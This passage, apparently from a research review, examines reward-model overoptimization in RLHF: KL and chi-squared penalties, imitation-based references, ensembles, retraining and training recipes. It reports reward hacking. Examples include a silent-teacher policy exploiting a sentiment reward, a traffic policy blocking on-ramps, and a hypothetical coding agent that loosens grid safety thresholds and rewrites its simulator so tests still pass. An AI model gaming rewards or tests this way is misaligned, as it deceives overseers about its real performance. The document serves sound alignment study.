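To check whether the heavy-tailed case matters in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two real reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 shorter sequences written by a chat version of Llama, which are much closer to what a policy would produce.

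The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for text written by Llama. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, since one plot had an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. The researchers gave more weight to the result on Llama's text because RLHF would not start from a model that writes random tokens.

They also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, with a method developed for attacking chatbots. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's output, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of responses would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. In the heavy-tailed example above, a gain of 100 points required a KL of only 0.001 nats. This search found nothing resembling catastrophic Goodhart.

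The tests are reassuring about these two models but aren't conclusive. Kwa and colleagues point out that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and that they searched very few of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. A sample of 16,000 would miss a one-in-22,000 behaviour almost half the time, and 10 nats of KL divergence can make such a behaviour certain. The same sample would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-billion exploit.

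A developer can rule out the vanishing-KL exploits by capping the reward, for instance by clipping it. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping also doesn't fix errors like those in the three-response example, where every reward was already within a narrow range.

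Kwa and colleagues conclude that KL regularization alone cannot explain RLHF's success. If the reward model's errors had heavy tails, the KL penalty could not be relied on to prevent exploitation. If they have light tails, the penalty can help, but then part of the explanation is that the reward model's extreme errors are rare or small. The sceptic's argument also depends on a fact like this about the reward model. That doesn't mean the reward model has learned human values, since even a very inaccurate model, such as one that gives random scores between 0 and 1, can have light-tailed errors.

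### Penalizing the probability ratio itself

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose replacing KL with a measure that punishes large ratios far more. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - 1$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the policy makes the million-point exploit 100,000 times more likely and uses it once in 10,000 responses. This adds 0.001 to the KL and 10 to the chi-squared divergence. A quantilizer that picks from the top eleventh of responses also has a chi-squared divergence of 10 and a KL of 2.4 nats. Limits set at those two values would both allow the quantilizer, but a policy could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most 0.3% under the chi-squared limit, compared with 21% under the KL limit.

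Laidlaw and colleagues assume that people choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in familiar situations. They therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward have some positive correlation $r$ across the starting model's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the starting model's. In one of their examples, a traffic simulation, average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. But a policy that optimizes average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves fast while other cars wait indefinitely.

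Write $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ for the changes in true and proxy reward from the starting model, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting model. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the right-hand side is positive, the policy must be better than the starting model. This guarantee is more useful than the quantilizer's, which only limits harm. It also gets stronger as the reward model becomes more accurate, because a higher correlation makes the subtracted term smaller.

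No policy can raise the proxy reward by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. To meet the condition for a guaranteed improvement, a policy must therefore achieve more than $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ of the largest proxy gain possible at its divergence from the starting model. That share is 44% when the correlation $r$ is 0.9, and 71% when it is 0.7. A policy that drifts away from the starting model in ways that don't raise the proxy reward loses the guarantee. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not guarantee that any policy will satisfy the condition, and they show that guaranteeing an improvement is difficult in general.

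The developer also has to know $r$, which rare exploits make hard to measure. Suppose that proxy and true reward agree perfectly on ordinary responses, with a standard deviation of 1, and differ only on a one-in-a-billion response that the proxy scores at 1,000,000. In any sample of practical size, the correlation would look perfect. The actual correlation is about 0.03, because that single response accounts for nearly all the variance in the proxy. The theorem still holds, but a developer who used the measured correlation would greatly overestimate what it guarantees.

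Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method on RLHF, using a larger reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The table gives each method's median true reward over five training runs with its best penalty coefficient.

| Policy | True reward | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.37 | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
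| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the policy became much worse than the starting model, so some limit was necessary in this setting. The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was only 0.13, less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The researchers also picked the best coefficients by looking at the "true" reward, which a developer could not do. They did not compare against a policy trained directly on the "true" reward, because they found that strong enough optimization could exploit that reward model as well.

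The other environments in *Correlated Proxies* show a weakness in the usual penalty on each action's divergence from the starting policy, and it could matter for language models acting as agents. In a diabetes treatment simulation, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the starting policy at each step, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The usual penalty barely reflected this drift, if at all. Laidlaw and colleagues got better results by penalizing changes in the situations the policy reached. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single chatbot response, but they differ when a model uses tools or acts over many turns.

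### When the starting model is an imitation

All these guarantees are relative to the starting model, which developers trust only because it imitates people. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model that stays close to an imitation of people may not stay close to the people themselves.

Suppose that people never perform a certain act, but an imitator gives it a probability of 0.5% because its data cannot rule the act out. The imitation is excellent, since the people's behaviour is only 0.005 nats from the imitator's in KL divergence. But a policy that always performs the act is only 5.3 nats from the imitator. A KL penalty toward the people themselves would have excluded the act entirely, because any policy that ever performed it would be infinitely far from them.

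A careful imitator must give such acts some probability, especially in situations its data do not cover. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every computable way of predicting human behaviour. It initially halves a predictor's weight for each extra bit in its program, then updates on what people do. They prove that once some simple event happens for the first time, some policy gets nearly the maximum possible reward with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safely the people acted.

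The proof has four steps:

1. Take any predictor the imitator considers. Construct a variant that makes the same predictions until a particular new event happens, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly maximal reward.
2. The variant needs a slightly longer program, which has to describe the reward, the event and one number used in the search for a good policy. If that takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the variant starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight.
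3. Until the event happens, the two make identical predictions, so no amount of data about people can lower the variant's weight relative to the original's.
4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking behaviour a share of roughly $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy that switches to it has a total KL of about $\Delta \log 2$ nats at most, or 0.69 nats per bit, however long it continues.

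The event could be anything simple that has never happened before. More data about people helps only because the remaining new events become more complex, and Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity grows extremely slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem does not show that 10 nats would be enough for this. Even a short program can take hundreds of bits, and 1,000 bits is 693 nats, which would be a very large KL divergence for one response. But the theorem covers everything an agent does after the event, and an agent that diverged by 10 nats on each of 100 responses would diverge by 1,000 nats in total. Limiting KL separately for each response therefore sets no fixed limit on the total.

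### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in an actual language model. They set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, a pretrained model, wrote the student's lines and was also the starting model for the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each of the student's replies between 0 and 1, and the teacher's policy received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

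They found an ordinary KL penalty hard to tune. A weak penalty didn't restrain the policy once it had found a rewarding strategy, and a strong one kept the policy from learning anything. They therefore built the policy so that its KL over a whole conversation could not exceed a fixed budget, and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because its policy earned much less reward than the others.

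The policies learned to give empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, so a conversation in which both sides stay silent fits many small rewards into 256 tokens. Most of the KL came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral predicted further silence, so continuing added almost no KL. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for this change, and the policy kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

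When GPT-3.5-turbo judged pairs of conversations, it preferred the 10-nat policy to the starting model in 15.3% of comparisons (±4.1 points) and the 20-nat policy to the starting model in 11.3% (±3.6 points). It preferred the 20-nat policy to the 10-nat policy in only 17.7%. Empty replies should be easy to recognize as a failure, even for a weak judge that could be unreliable on subtle questions.

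Cohen and colleagues connect this with their theory by pointing out that a policy within 10 nats of the starting model can show a behaviour in every conversation only if the starting model shows it in at least one in 22,000. They doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps responding to a student with silence. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates how often people do this, and the policy exploited that. But the policy with 10 nats was silent only some of the time, which weakens the argument. A policy can show a behaviour in half of its conversations and stay within 10 nats even if the starting model shows it just once in two billion.

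Longer conversations gave the policy more opportunity to use the same KL budget. When the researchers lengthened the chat but kept total KL fixed, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, even though KL per token had fallen. They therefore advise developers to think about total KL.

In the experiment, a modest KL budget clearly failed to preserve decent behaviour. It is weaker evidence about RLHF as developers practise it, because the reward was crude. A sum of sentiment scores rewards short conversational turns even if the classifier makes no mistakes, and no rater had compared silent conversations with helpful ones. Cohen and colleagues add that their results do not directly confirm the theorem, because the idealized imitator is not a realistic learning algorithm and current models and training are too weak to show the failure in full. They also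 did not show that high-reward behaviour is generally simple. They do think the experiment shows that training can amplify simple behaviours that people would hardly ever choose but to which an imitator assigns some probability.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different starting model that would avoid the problem. The model keeps a set of plausible predictors of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three predictors put the chance of an action at 5%, 2% and 0%, the model uses 0%. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a human for help.

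If the set includes the correct predictor, this imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. Every policy is then at least as far from the imitator as from the people, so a limit on a policy's KL from the imitator also limits its KL from the people. The imitator gives zero probability to acts that people never perform, so no policy with a finite KL from it can perform them. Earlier work by Cohen and others showed that the cubes of the probabilities of requesting help have a finite sum, so the requests also become rarer over time.

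Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the full set of predictors with a group of models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might leave out the predictor that matters. An agent held this close to human behaviour might also be unable to do much that people can't. For current RLHF, the proposal mainly shows how much a real guarantee would require. The starting model would have to assign little or no probability to anything its demonstrators might not do, whereas pretraining rewards a language model for assigning some probability to every possibility.

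### Limited capability and misspecified goals

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address the sceptic's broader idea that a flawed objective is useful only while the system pursuing it is weak. They study objectives that judge an agent by outcomes rather than actions. In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. A highly capable agent could loosen the safety thresholds that cause protective shutdowns, then rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent that acted at random would be useless but unlikely to do much damage.

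Their first theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the designer's preferences that a proxy must contain to be safe for an agent that maximizes it perfectly. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first depends on how much better a safe result is than the result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The second is $1/p$, where $p$ is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the designer has to give information about a very large number of them.

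If the safety threshold is 0.5, on a scale where the best outcome is 1, and pursuing an arbitrary goal gives about 0.01, the first factor is 2.3 bits. If the agent also has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of attaining any particular outcome, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One human comparison supplies at most one bit, and the reward models in the experiments above learned from thousands or tens of thousands of comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suppose that specifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes, and so suggest far larger totals, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

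Whether such totals are realistic depends mostly on generalization. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other, which is plainly false of people's preferences. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the requirement stays just as large if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a broad group, such as every future in which the grid keeps working, would probably contain an outcome that a capable agent could attain. Then $p$ would be close to 1 and the second factor would almost disappear. Reward models also begin as pretrained language models, so their information about preferences comes from a vast body of text as well as from raters.

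For a chatbot that answers one question, the theorem sets a very weak requirement. If the reward model scores only the text, the outcome is the response itself, and the policy can produce any response. Then $p = 1$, and the requirement in the example falls to 2.3 bits. The requirement is stronger for agents whose reward depends on what happens in the world.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a result in favour of mild optimization, which they call Goldilocks' Law. They use a KL penalty toward an uninformed policy, meaning one chosen without information about the environment or the designer's preferences. They assume that some of the policies that look equally good without this information turn out better than others. Then for any positive limit on information, however small, there is a proxy within that limit and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the uninformed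 policy.

So a proxy that would be catastrophic if optimized perfectly can still be useful to a limited optimizer. This matches the sceptic's picture of RLHF, but the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy exists, so what the proxy contains still matters. Marklund and colleagues list KL penalties and early stopping as the usual ways to limit capability, and note that both also limit how useful the system can be. Their results do not cover a model that developers train this way and then deploy without further training, since it may not pursue any objective, and do not establish when such a model is safe.

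## How much further a better reward model can be optimized

If weak optimization can work with a poor proxy, stronger optimization should work with a better one. This suggests a rival explanation for RLHF's limits, in which the reward model's accuracy determines how much optimization is safe, and developers stop where their reward models become unreliable. Gao and colleagues' experiments give this some support, since larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak in gold reward. The sceptic can accept that too, so the disagreement is about how far the stopping point moves when the reward model improves, and what the improvement requires.

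### What a given number of comparisons can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) asks how large a KL budget a developer should allow for a given amount of preference data. Its simplified model has a large collection of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution. The standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how much responses vary in quality. Each response suits a given prompt with probability $p$. When $p$ is high, prompts share many suitable responses, so comparisons collected for one prompt help with others. The starting model picks a suitable response regardless of its quality. The developer has $M$ comparisons, which the policy may use in any way, and a KL budget of $K$ nats.

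On average, the policy's true reward can then exceed the starting model's by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two quantities in the minimum separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality. If a policy is $K$ nats from the starting model, its average of any quantity $f$ is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the starting model's average of $e^f$. Let $f$ be $t$ times the amount by which a response's reward exceeds the mean, for some positive number $t$. Because the rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

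$$\text{gain} \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

This holds for every positive $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Unlimited data would not raise this limit.

For the data, the argument is a matter of counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and the developer knows nothing about the rest, so the expected reward of any other response is just the mean. Of the compared responses, an average of at most $2pM$ suit the current prompt. Even with perfect knowledge of their quality, a policy can do no better than pick the best one. The largest of $N$ independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ on average, which gives the limit in terms of $M$. (The extra 1 inside the logarithm allows for falling back on an average response.)

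Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this limit. The developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, which ranks them completely. For each prompt, the policy draws a random group of about $e^K$ suitable responses from the ranked ones and gives the highest-ranked one. For a fixed $p$ and large $M$ and $K$, the policy's gain is within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the upper limit. The gain grows with $K$ and $M$ in the same way when raters' choices are noisy and follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

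A KL budget much larger than $\log(2pM)$ therefore brings no further benefit, and Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the budget in line with $\log(pM)$. With $p = 0.1$, a value chosen only for illustration, the upper limit gives these figures:

| Comparisons | Largest useful KL budget (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 100,000 | 9.9 | 4.4σ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 4.9σ |
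| 80 trillion | 30.4 | 7.8σ |

Doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of the dataset size, which means raising the size to roughly the fourth power. Here, that means going from 10,000 comparisons to 80 trillion. The rival explanation is therefore right about the direction of the trade-off, but even a small gain takes far more data. A developer who stopped near 10 nats might have a respectable dataset, and collecting ten times as many comparisons would justify only about 2.3 more nats.

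Real RLHF could exceed these figures, because the model, like Marklund and colleagues' theorem, leaves out generalization from one response to others.

The theory also doesn't predict the fall in quality that experiments find. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy reward of a response is its expected true reward given the comparisons. An unfamiliar response gets an average score, so there are no inflated scores for extra optimization to exploit, and the gain levels off. But trained reward models give some unfamiliar responses very high scores. A lack of data therefore explains why gains level off, but quality falls only if the reward model also gives high scores to poor responses.

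### Testing the bound on trained reward models

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to test the predicted growth as data increases. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000.

For each proxy, they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with $n$ up to 8,192, or about 8 nats, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any $n$. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks with an $R^2$ of 0.992 (1 would be a perfect fit), but a line in $\log M$ did almost as well at 0.990. Lines in $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ were clearly worse, at 0.803 and 0.571.

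It's hard to tell $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ because they have nearly the same shape over this range. With the two larger proxies and noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better. With the smallest proxy and noisy labels, $\log M$ fit slightly better. The choice matters a lot for extrapolation, since doubling the gain would require squaring the amount of data under $\log M$, but raising it to the fourth power under $\sqrt{\log M}$. The fitted lines also had a free intercept, so neither rule describes the measured gains exactly. Still, the experiment shows that returns to data diminish quickly.

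The fit held even though the gold scores were not normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined. It also held when they replaced best-of-n with the formula for the optimal penalized policy, applied to the 8,192 sampled responses. However, they did not test the fit with human labels or with a trained policy. Every response came from the starting model, whereas reinforcement learning can make a policy produce text that no sample of this size would contain. The fits also describe how high the peak is, so they only indirectly support the advice about where to set the KL budget.

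### Retraining on fresh comparisons

A developer can also choose where new comparisons come from. In iterated RLHF, the developer optimizes the policy for a while, collects comparisons between its current responses, retrains the reward model and continues. The reward model then learns about the kinds of response the policy has started to give.

Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict how much this should help. Suppose that training covers a total distance $d$ from the starting model, where $d$ is the square root of the KL, in $k$ rounds of length $d/k$. If every round follows the same curve, each one adds

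$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Adding up the $k$ rounds gives

$$d\left(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d + \beta_{\text{RL}} \log k\right)$$

The predicted improvement over a single round covering the same distance is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. The calculation assumes that the two coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances from successive rounds add up. It leaves the $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ term unchanged, so retraining would not reverse the loss that noise in the reward model causes from the start.

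With the invented coefficients used earlier ($\alpha_{\text{RL}} = 0.45$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}} = 0.15$), one round peaks at 55 nats with a gold reward of 1.1. Four rounds over the same total distance would reach 2.65. If the developer instead ran each round to its own peak, four rounds would give four times the gold reward of one round, at sixteen times the KL. The gold reward would keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds, without limit.

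Gao and colleagues say that the result can hold only up to some number of rounds, because as the rounds get shorter, each one covers only the very start of the curve, where the formula fails.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and mostly 70-million-parameter proxy reward models. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. In the first round, gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and fell below zero. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. Retraining the proxy let the policy move much further before its responses became bad. But for most versions of the method, the gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in all of them.

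The best version trained each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far. By the fourth round it had four times the original data, so part of its advantage may have come from having more comparisons. Reward models trained only on the latest round's comparisons also did far better than the first reward model, with the same amount of data, so the source of the comparisons evidently matters as well as their number.

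Wolf and colleagues got their most reliable results by restarting the policy from the starting model in every round. Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes that each round continues from the last policy, which was the method that did worst in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. Those policies overoptimized in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold reward at or below zero in the third and fourth. One cause was that their responses had lost variety, so later training had little to select from. Even a developer who plans to retrain therefore has to stop each round before the policy deteriorates.

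### Ensembles and pessimism

Developers can also try to detect when a reward model's score is unreliable, for example by training several reward models and checking whether they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The last two methods are pessimistic, because a response gets a low score if only some of the reward models rate it highly.

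With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats, the ensembles improved final gold reward by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters, the improvement rose to about 75%. Neither pessimistic method overoptimized, but simple averaging did when the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, pessimism reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent the rest without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and this stronger penalty made the final policy considerably worse. Better scores therefore made it possible to use a penalty 20 times weaker, but some penalty was still necessary.

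An ensemble can only catch errors that its members don't share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), using reward models trained mainly on human comparisons. They pretrained five networks with different seeds, then fine-tuned each five times. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when two from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. The reward models also disagreed more as a policy optimized against one of them.

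Ensembles whose members had different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that shared one, and both beat single reward models. But the members of even the more varied ensembles shared biases, which optimization amplified. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. If a bias is in the comparisons, or is easy for every network to learn from them, all the reward models will give similar wrong scores.

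*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for a different kind of judge. It used several language models to evaluate solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers could check the solutions' true accuracy. Training was smoother than with a single evaluator but later collapsed in the same way, with the combined reward still rising as accuracy fell. The policy had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

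Pessimism can also be built into how responses are selected. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that best-of-n eventually suffers from reward hacking as $n$ grows if the reward model is imperfect. They propose an alternative that accounts for uncertainty about the reward when accepting or rejecting sampled responses, and prove that its performance does not get worse with more samples. Extra samples may still stop improving the result, and what the method can achieve depends on how likely the starting model is to give good responses.

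Too much caution can also limit how far the policy improves. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) compares several ways of training against an uncertain reward. Standard worst-case training, which maximizes the policy's reward under the least favourable plausible reward function, reached a peak gold reward of only 0.79, compared with 1.20 for ordinary PPO, 1.27 for GRPO and 1.43 for the paper's own method. That method measures how far the policy falls short of the best policy for each plausible reward function, and tries to keep the largest shortfall small. This makes more use of the proxy's ranking of responses, which standard worst-case training can discard.

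### Getting more from the same reward model

All the methods so far change the reward that the policy receives. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) keeps that reward and changes how training searches for high scores. The method rests on the assumption that two responses with nearly the same meaning should be nearly equal in quality, so a narrow spike in the proxy reward is probably a mistake. It penalizes the squared size of the gradient of the expected proxy reward, which steers training toward broad peaks, where small changes in the policy's weights make little difference to its reward.

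Their proof that broad peaks are associated with more accurate scores assumes that responses vary continuously. Text doesn't, so the case for the method rests mainly on experiments. In one experiment, they trained policies of three sizes to follow instructions, tuning each method's strength separately. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the policy's response to a reference response.

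| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularization did better than the KL penalty at every size, without any explicit pressure to stay near the starting model, so a KL penalty was not essential here, as in Gao and colleagues' runs. But the result doesn't show that optimization can go on indefinitely, because the researchers stopped all these runs early based on win rates. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the outputs and had also supplied the preference labels, so its judgments would have repeated any mistakes in those labels.

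Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace its starting model with the current policy. In theory, this should have the same effect as weakening the penalty. The optimum after one round is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r/\beta}$. Using this optimum as the new reference gives $\pi_0\, e^{2r/\beta}$ after the second round, and $i$ rounds give the same optimum as a single round with coefficient $\beta/i$.

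In practice the two were not the same. On Reddit summaries, a 1-billion-parameter policy with resets beat the reference summary 78.1% of the time according to a gold reward model, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary KL penalty. No fixed value of $\beta$ matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the later part of each round, when the gradient shrinks and training settles into a flatter region where the reward model is more accurate. (The benefit was not universal. One of the four policies they tested did slightly worse with resets, at 82.0% compared with 82.5%.)

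These results complicate the rival explanation, because a reward model has no single limit on how much optimization is safe. Different training methods expose different errors in it. If accuracy alone determined that limit, two methods that used the same reward model should get about the same benefit from it.

The researchers acknowledge that their method could favour a peak that is broad but wrong. They did not see this happen, but the shared biases that Eisenstein and colleagues found may be an example. A reward model that overrates long answers probably overrates a huge number of slightly different long answers, so the error would not be a narrow spike that the method could avoid.

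### Wider accuracy or better-learned values

Most of these gains seem to come from making reward models accurate over a wider range of responses, or from making better use of the range where they were already accurate, rather than from capturing more of what people value. Gradient regularization used the same reward model, so its gains cannot have come from improving that model. The members of an ensemble are all trained on the same comparisons, so combining them mainly reduces random errors and shows where their scores are unreliable.

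Retraining adds information about preferences. If it teaches the reward model general criteria, the model should need less correction as the policy moves on to new kinds of response. Wolf and colleagues found some progress of this kind. In every round, the distribution of the proxy's scores diverged from the gold model's at high KL, but it diverged fastest in the first round. Later reward models still failed beyond some point, but that point came at a higher KL.

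*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) provides the best evidence that the content of feedback can matter as well as its quantity. Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, to write short stories, using the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1 in place of a human expert. Claude critiqued and scored each story. They trained proxy reward models on this feedback, optimized Qwen against them, and periodically collected new critiques to update the reward models.

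When the proxy learned only from the scores, the policy overoptimized it within 200 steps in every round. Each update sharply restored the proxy's agreement with the expert on the current policy's stories, but the agreement disappeared as the policy changed, as would be expected if the updates improved the proxy only locally. A proxy trained on the same amount of data, but with the full critiques, stayed reliable for much longer. With enough feedback, it let the policy improve as much as direct training on the expert's scores, which used three times as many expert judgements. With about a twentieth of the expert judgements, it still gave roughly 80% of that improvement.

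The proxy may have learned from the critiques why one story is preferable to another, and those reasons may carry over to unfamiliar stories better than scores do. But one proxy also wrote out an assessment before scoring a story, while the other produced a number directly, so some of the robustness may have come from the reasoning. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Claude Opus 4.1 also both wrote the critiques used to train the proxy and judged the results, so the proxy could have learned that model's taste in fiction thoroughly, including any preferences that human readers would not share.

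## How strongly deployed models are optimized

The sceptical argument assumes that developers keep optimization weak. We can check this for models whose developers have published their training settings. These developers have mostly used short runs when training against a learned reward model, but they have sometimes trained for much longer, with almost no KL penalty, when the reward is verifiable, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

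### Recipes for learned rewards

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning on 256,000 sampled responses, in 500 rounds of 512, with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02. They report that the best values of $\beta$ were around 0.01 to 0.02, and that 0 and 2 both gave poor results. They also mixed in eight pretraining examples for every response, because their first RLHF runs had made the model worse on public benchmarks such as SQuADv2 and DROP. This probably restrained the policy too, although neither $\beta$ nor the number of rounds reflects it.

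*Llama 2* (2023), which describes Meta's open chat models, gives even smaller KL penalty coefficients and similar training lengths. Meta trained each model for about 200 to 400 rounds, using evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. A round took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its reinforcement learning lasted between 18 and 37 hours.

The table adds three more recipes. *Baichuan 2* (2023) describes another family of open chat models, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) presents a framework for research on human feedback, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares training methods.

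| Recipe | KL coefficient β | Length of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | 500 rounds |
| *AlpacaFarm*, with human feedback | 0.02 | 390 rounds |
| *Llama 2*, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 0.01 | 200 to 400 rounds |
| *Llama 2*, 34 and 70 billion parameters | 0.005 | 200 to 400 rounds |
| *Baichuan 2* | 0.2, falling to 0.005 | 350 rounds |
| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.05 or 0.0325 | one pass through the data |

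These coefficients could not by themselves have kept the policies close to their starting models. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy's KL at coefficient $\beta$ is $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, this formula roughly matches the KLs Stiennon and colleagues measured at coefficients from 0.05 to 0.10. The same $\sigma$ would give about 110 nats at $\beta = 0.02$ and 1,800 at $\beta = 0.005$.

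This extrapolation is crude, because projects scale their rewards differently and real scores won't stay normally distributed that far into the tail. Still, it suggests that most of these policies would have gone well past 10 nats if training had continued, so the short runs probably did much to limit optimization.

Longer runs didn't seem to help anyway. In *AlpacaFarm*, performance typically peaked very early in the 390 rounds. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tried up to three passes through the data and found that going beyond one brought no improvement and sometimes made training collapse. It also found that 70-billion-parameter reward models worked better with the lower coefficient of 0.0325, while smaller ones did not benefit from it. This fits the earlier evidence that better reward models tolerate more optimization, but by the formula above, the change would let the policy's KL grow only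 about 2.4 times as large.

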